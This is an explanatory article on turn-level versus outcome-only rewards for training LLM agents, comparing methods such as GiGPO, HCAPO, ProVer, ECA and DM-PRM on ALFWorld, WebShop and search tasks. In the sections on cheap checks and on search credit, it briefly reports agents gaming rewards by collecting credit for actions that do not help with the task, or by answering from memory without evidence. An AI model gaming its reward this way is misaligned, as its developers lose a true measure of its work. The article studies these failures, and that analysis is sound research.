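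## When do turn-level rewards beat outcome-only rewards in agent tasks?

One of the DeepSeek team's objections to process reward models was that general reasoning has no obvious unit to score. Agent tasks do have one, because the environment responds after every turn. Methods that give each turn its own credit have usually beaten outcome-only GRPO on these tasks, by anywhere from 1 to more than 20 percentage points. Most of the evidence comes from small models on four kinds of test:

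- In ALFWorld, the agent does household tasks in a text simulation, such as heating a cup and putting it in a cabinet, and has up to 50 turns.
- In WebShop, it searches a simulated store with 1.1 million products for an item that matches an instruction, then buys it.
- In ScienceWorld, it carries out elementary science experiments in text.
- In question answering with search, it sends queries to a search engine, reads the passages that come back and gives a short answer.

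Turn-PPO, VETTA, FACTOR and HiPER train a critic for such tasks. Other methods assign turn-level credit without a critic, and none of the experiments described below for these other methods used ScienceWorld.

### Credit from the attempts already made

GRPO samples several attempts at the same task, and these attempts often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses these repeated states to assign credit to individual actions. Its method, GiGPO, groups all actions taken from the same state and subtracts the group's average discounted return from each action's discounted return. It then adds the result to GRPO's advantage for the whole episode.

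Suppose that in one shopping attempt, an agent opens the wrong bed's page from the search results, goes back, opens the right one and buys the bed. In another attempt, it clicks to the next page of results and fails. With a discount of 0.95 per turn, the three actions taken from the first results page have returns of 0.86, 0.95 and 0. Subtracting their average of 0.60 gives +0.25 for opening the wrong bed's page, +0.35 for opening the right one and −0.60 for going to the next page. The actions are ranked correctly, but opening the wrong bed's page gets positive credit, and it ranks below opening the right one only because of the discount.

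GiGPO raised average success over three training runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 77.6% to 90.8% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 72.8% on WebShop. A version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation reached 75.2% on WebShop. The extra calculations took about half a second in a six-minute training iteration. GiGPO needs states to repeat. More than 65% of states did so in ALFWorld, but if none do, the method is identical to GRPO.

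HCAPO doesn't need repeated states. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add the successful outcome to the model's prompt and recompute the probability of each action it took. In theory, an action's credit should be multiplied by

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{state, success})}{P(\text{action} \mid \text{state})},$$

which is above 1 if knowing about the success makes the action more likely. HCAPO replaces the denominator with the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the episode, and this changes what the ratio measures. Suppose that average is 0.6. An obvious action with a probability of 0.9, with or without hindsight, should have a ratio of 1 but gets 1.5. A decisive action whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 should have a ratio of 4 but gets 0.67. HCAPO limits the damage by setting negative hindsight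 credit to zero in successful attempts.

HCAPO reached 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, close to GiGPO's scores with the same 7-billion-parameter model. Spreading credit over neighboring turns raised the ALFWorld score to 96.9%.

A third method, iStar, learns step rewards from preferences between episodes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, pair better and worse attempts at the same task and train a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to favor the better one. The reward for turn $a_k$ after history $H_k$ is then

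$$r_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_k \mid H_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid H_k)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the latest copy of the policy. PRIME does the same for single tokens, and iStar shares its weakness: the rewards can rank whole episodes correctly and still credit the wrong turns.

Preferences have the advantage of not requiring a checkable answer. On SOTOPIA, a test of simulated social conversations, Liu and colleagues report that iStar improved goal completion by up to 14% when the agent talked to itself and 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. They also report that iStar outperformed GRPO and GiGPO on WebShop and a visual version of Sokoban, but those results use the best validation score from training, which favors checkpoints that scored well by chance.

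### Testing one segment with new attempts

VinePPO's repeated continuations from every step are expensive for agents, because each one has to restore the environment and may take dozens of turns. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the cost by testing only one segment per group. Their method, ProVer, works in three stages:

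1. A language-model judge compares a successful attempt with the failed ones and picks a segment of up to four turns that may explain the difference.
2. The current policy continues eight times from just before the segment and eight times from just after it.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment, ProVer adds the difference to GRPO's advantage for every token the model wrote in the segment.

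The judge therefore chooses which segments to test, but not how much credit they get. The estimates are still noisy. If the policy succeeds half the time from both the start and the end of a segment, the segment has no effect, but it will appear to help in about 40% of such tests and get an average bonus of 0.24 when it does. These errors don't cancel out because negative estimates are ignored.

The results for the larger of two models, Qwen3.5-4B, include several useful controls:

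| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| GRPO with extra attempts | 93.3% | 44.9% | 41.2% |
| ProVer with random segments | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| A language model labels every action | 95.3% | 48.1% | 43.5% |
| ProVer | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% |

Choosing the segment well seems to matter most. With random segments, ProVer scored slightly lower than GRPO on average. On the search questions, the policy's own continuations showed a positive effect for 62.5% of the segments the judge chose, but only 19.5% of random ones. The judge doesn't have to be a leading model, since a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well on ALFWorld, though worse on the other two tests.

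### Scoring what each turn achieved

For search tasks, *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by how much the retrieved documents raise the probability of the correct answer. Let $D_k$ be all the documents found by the first $k$ searches. A frozen copy of the policy reads only the question and these documents, and $\Phi(D_k)$ is the average log-probability it gives the tokens of the reference answer. The frozen copy doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't raise the score just by mentioning possible answers.

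With a maximum of three searches, the raw credit for search $k$ is

$$U_k = \frac{\Phi(D_3) - \Phi(D_{k-1})}{6}.$$

For example, if the score starts at −8 and then goes to −4, −7 and −7, ECA gives the three searches credits of +1/6, −1/2 and 0. A search also gets credit for later discoveries, which helps if it found the name of a film's director and the next search found the director's birthplace. But an irrelevant search can get credit in the same way, because ECA blocks positive credit only for searches that return no new documents.

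ECA normalizes this credit, clips it to between −0.2 and +0.2, and adds it to the tokens of the search turn. The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but the potential isn't zero at the end, so Ng and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply. By design, an agent can earn credit for finding good evidence even if it then gives the wrong answer.

The scores below are averages over seven sets of questions:

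| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.75% | 29.93% |
| GRPO | 37.19% | 37.82% |
| RLOO | 35.43% | 40.56% |
| GiGPO | 36.96% | 41.09% |
| ECA | 38.22% | 42.62% |

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that ECA's benefit grows strongly with model size is doubtful. ECA's gain over GRPO rises from 1.03 points with the smaller model to 4.80 with the larger one, but its gain over RLOO falls from 2.79 to 2.06. RLOO also uses only the outcome, but compares each attempt with the average of the others. GRPO barely improved when the model more than doubled in size, so the 4.80 points may partly reflect a poor GRPO run. About a quarter of that gain also comes from Bamboogle, where ECA answered ten more of the 125 questions correctly than GRPO did.

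*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) checks separately whether the agent found the evidence and whether it answered correctly. It penalizes a wrong answer less if the search found the evidence, and rewards a correct answer less if the agent ignored evidence it could have found. These adjustments change each token's advantage by at most 10%. Accuracy was 5.7 points higher than with Search-R1, an outcome-only method, for a 3-billion-parameter model, and 6.3 points higher for a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token.

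The paper also found that Search-R1 improved accuracy on Bamboogle, but the share of correct answers supported by retrieved evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. Outcome-only training had rewarded the model for answering from memory.

DM-PRM, the most general of these methods, asks another model about every turn. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. It reads a log of the episode, including the final result, and estimates the probability that each turn made progress toward completing the task. If $p$ is this probability, the turn's credit is

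$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 0.1)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all turns in the group of attempts. DM-PRM adds this credit to the advantage from GRPO or another method.

The formula worked on ALFWorld, but on WebShop it would have taught the agent to browse more and buy less, although the agent can't succeed without buying something. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases get low scores, while searches get high ones. Fan and colleagues noticed this before training and compared each WebShop action only with others of the same kind, such as one purchase with another.

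They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with three methods, each with and without DM-PRM. GraphGPO, like GiGPO, gets its turn-level credit from repeated states.

| Base method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% → 90.0% | 63.7% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% → 91.3% | 86.6% → 93.5% | 66.1% → 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% → 94.0% | 88.3% → 93.6% | 73.8% → 75.9% |

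The gains are much smaller when the base method already has turn-level credit, which suggests that DM-PRM and the state-based methods fix some of the same problems. But DM-PRM also uses outside knowledge. For ALFWorld, its question defines progress to include a useful new move, but not repeating a move or returning to a searched place without a reason. The trained agents explored more and circled less, so some of the gain may come from this advice.

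### Do longer episodes benefit more?

With outcome-only rewards, a turn's credit also depends on luck and mistakes in all the other turns, and there may be 49 of them in an ALFWorld episode. Zhang conjectures that as episodes get longer, precise credit assignment becomes a better use of compute than extra attempts.

Whether GiGPO's results on household tasks support this depends on how we measure the benefit. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, its success rate was 22.9 percentage points higher than GRPO's on tasks with two objects and 9.1 points higher on the simplest tasks, which involve one. But GRPO already succeeded on 85.3% of the simplest tasks, so there was less room for improvement. GiGPO failed 62% less often than GRPO on those tasks and 49% less often on the two-object tasks.

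DM-PRM showed the opposite pattern on two-object tasks, where it improved on GRPO by 17.2 points, its smallest gain across the six task types. Adding it to GiGPO lowered success on those tasks by 13.3 points. On WebShop, however, it gained more than 20 points when the agent had to select three product options, compared with 13.1 points overall.

Comparisons between benchmarks are no clearer. With the 2-billion-parameter model, ProVer gained most on ALFWorld and least on search questions. With the 4-billion-parameter model, it gained 6.1 points on search questions and 4.5 on ALFWorld, although the ALFWorld attempts used about six times as many tokens. But GRPO was already within 6.2 points of a perfect score on ALFWorld with that model. A proper test would vary only the number of turns, with the same task and starting success rate, and none of these comparisons does that.

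### What happens when every attempt fails?

GRPO can't learn from the outcome when every attempt in a group fails, which is common early in training. In the first iteration of Fan and colleagues' experiments, this happened in 9 of 16 groups on ALFWorld and 14 of 16 on WebShop. Even then, DM-PRM can distinguish an agent that opened the right fridge from one that walked in circles. DM-PRM was ahead of GRPO and GiGPO from iteration 10 to 110 in all three ALFWorld training runs.

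That early lead is consistent with learning from failed groups, but other results show that a signal in such groups is neither sufficient nor necessary for a gain. In ECA's experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, every attempt failed in 40% of groups, and ECA supplied a signal in 97.8% of them. A variant that credited only the words of the search query, not the reasoning before it, supplied a signal in 98.0% but scored 35.27%, below GRPO's 37.19%. Giving every token in the episode the credit for the first search also did worse than GRPO, at 36.42%. To produce a gain, the signal also has to reach the right tokens.

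Three of the methods improved on GRPO while learning almost nothing from groups where every attempt fails. ProVer skips these groups because it needs a successful attempt to examine. HCAPO multiplies its hindsight credit by the final reward, which is zero. GiGPO compares returns that are all zero, apart from any small penalties for invalid commands. Their gains must come mainly from groups with at least one success.

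*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for search agents. Credit for retrieving evidence helped both when all the answers in a group earned the same reward and when their rewards differed. It worked best when only the search that found the evidence received it.

DM-PRM also improved results more on ALFWorld, where fewer groups failed completely at the start. This is weak evidence because the method used different settings for the two tasks, but it doesn't suggest that the gain simply increases with the number of failed groups.

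### Are cheap checks enough?

If a program can check an intermediate result, turn-level credit doesn't have to depend on noisy comparisons between final outcomes. In search, for example, a system can compare the retrieved documents with a known answer. ECA and *Grounded Credit Assignment* both show that this can improve training.

But the gains on search questions are smaller than many of those on ALFWorld, where GiGPO uses no intermediate checks. The measures differ, so we can't compare the gains directly, but these results don't show that tasks with easy intermediate checks benefit most. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* found that a more constrained measure of evidence isn't necessarily more useful for training.

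Agents can exploit a check that takes little compute if it measures the wrong thing. When Fan and colleagues replaced the decision model with a simple rule, the agent learned to collect credit for actions that didn't help with the task. ECA's score relies on one version of the reference answer, and it can miss an essential document that doesn't make that answer more likely by itself. Even exact checks of intermediate values failed to help in some logic puzzles.

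### How much depends on the baseline?

Several groups have compared GiGPO with GRPO, so we can see how well one result holds up. The figures show GiGPO's lead in percentage points, using the version that divides by the standard deviation where the paper specifies one:

| Experiment | Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +13.9 | +8.2 | – |
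| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | +13.2 | +6.7 | – |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | +20.0 | +7.0 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | – | – | −0.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | +3.3 |
| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B | +1.7 | +2.1 | +0.6 |
| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | +3.2 | −4.8 | +0.9 |

Fan and colleagues reproduced the original gains with the same model family and GiGPO's released code. Jung and colleagues used newer models and different training software, and found little benefit on average. Their GRPO baselines already had success rates of 84% and 94% on ALFWorld, which left less room for improvement. But GRPO succeeded less than half the time on WebShop, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the result. Turn-level credit may have helped the newer models less, or GiGPO may have worked poorly in the new set-up.

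GRPO's reported score also varies between papers. For Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, Feng and colleagues report 77.6%, while the HiPER paper reports 85.4%. HCAPO beats the first figure by 13.8 points but would beat the second by 6.0.

Some papers reuse baseline scores instead of retraining the baselines. The GRPO scores in the HCAPO paper match Feng and colleagues' to the first decimal place on both tasks. All six WebShop scores for PPO, GRPO and GiGPO in the HiPER comparison also match theirs. Fan and colleagues retrained GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO, but say they took their PPO and RLOO scores from Feng and colleagues' paper. Reusing scores saves compute, but one weak or lucky baseline can then affect several papers, and any difference in software or evaluation becomes part of the apparent gain.

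Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment, 27 of which involve agents. Nearly all of them compare their method with episode-level training (40) and test the effect of the credit mechanism (39). Other controls are less common:

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Same model, data and budget for the baseline | 19 |
| Only some of these matched | 21 |
| A measured figure for the extra cost of assigning credit | 21 |
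| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| Repeated evaluation of the same trained model only | 7 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nine of the ten papers with repeated training are among the 27 on agents. Zhang did not choose the papers at random, so these proportions may not apply to the whole field.

For the results above, Feng and colleagues trained with three random seeds, and Fan and colleagues trained their main ALFWorld methods three times. ProVer's error bars instead come from three evaluations of each trained model, so they don't show how much a new training run would change the scores.

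### More attempts or better credit?

Even a fair comparison of final scores doesn't show whether GRPO could have used the extra compute just as well. Zhang found no paper that answers this systematically. Jung and colleagues partly addressed it with a control published after his survey's cutoff. They gave GRPO as many extra attempts as ProVer used for its tests, and GRPO's average score changed by less than half a point with either model.

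But this was a limited increase in compute. With the larger model, ProVer generated only 2.4% more tokens than GRPO on ALFWorld, 11.6% more on WebShop and 16.8% more on search questions. GRPO might benefit from much more compute. Token counts also leave out the extra time and money ProVer needs. On search questions, each ProVer training step took 2.25 minutes, compared with 1.39 for GRPO, and required paid calls to the judge.

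Turn-level credit can also save compute by making episodes shorter. On ALFWorld, DM-PRM used over a third fewer environment steps than GRPO because its agents finished sooner, and the whole run took less time even with the added scoring. The calls to the decision model cost less than $20 per run. GiGPO, Feng and colleagues' method, adds almost no computation, so the main uncertainty is whether its gains carry over to new models and tasks.

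### Software and long web tasks

Zhang notes that researchers have evaluated credit-assignment methods on episodes of about 5 to 30 turns, while software agents often take 50 to 100 turns or more. His survey includes methods for interactive coding and command-line tasks, but he doesn't compare their performance because their models, budgets and tests differ too much.

None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of turn-level credit for a large model on software repair or long web tasks. The largest model they include is the 30-billion-parameter search agent in *Grounded Credit Assignment*. WebRL's experiments on WebArena changed the training tasks and the update rule as well as the credit assignment. SAO's comparison of token-level and turn-level critics also used a 30-billion-parameter model, not the much larger GLM-5.2.

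The methods may also be harder to use on such tasks. GiGPO needs several attempts to reach the same state, which becomes less likely once each attempt has edited different files. ProVer has to restore the environment at two points, and Zhang notes that resetting a code repository or browser session can take from seconds to minutes. ECA needs a known answer to compare with the documents, but a software task may provide only tests. Many useful early turns, such as finding the file that contains the bug, don't change which tests pass. DM-PRM avoids these requirements, but its decision model would have to recognize progress in a log of 100,000 tokens or more, which is much harder than noticing that an agent has opened the same cabinet twice.
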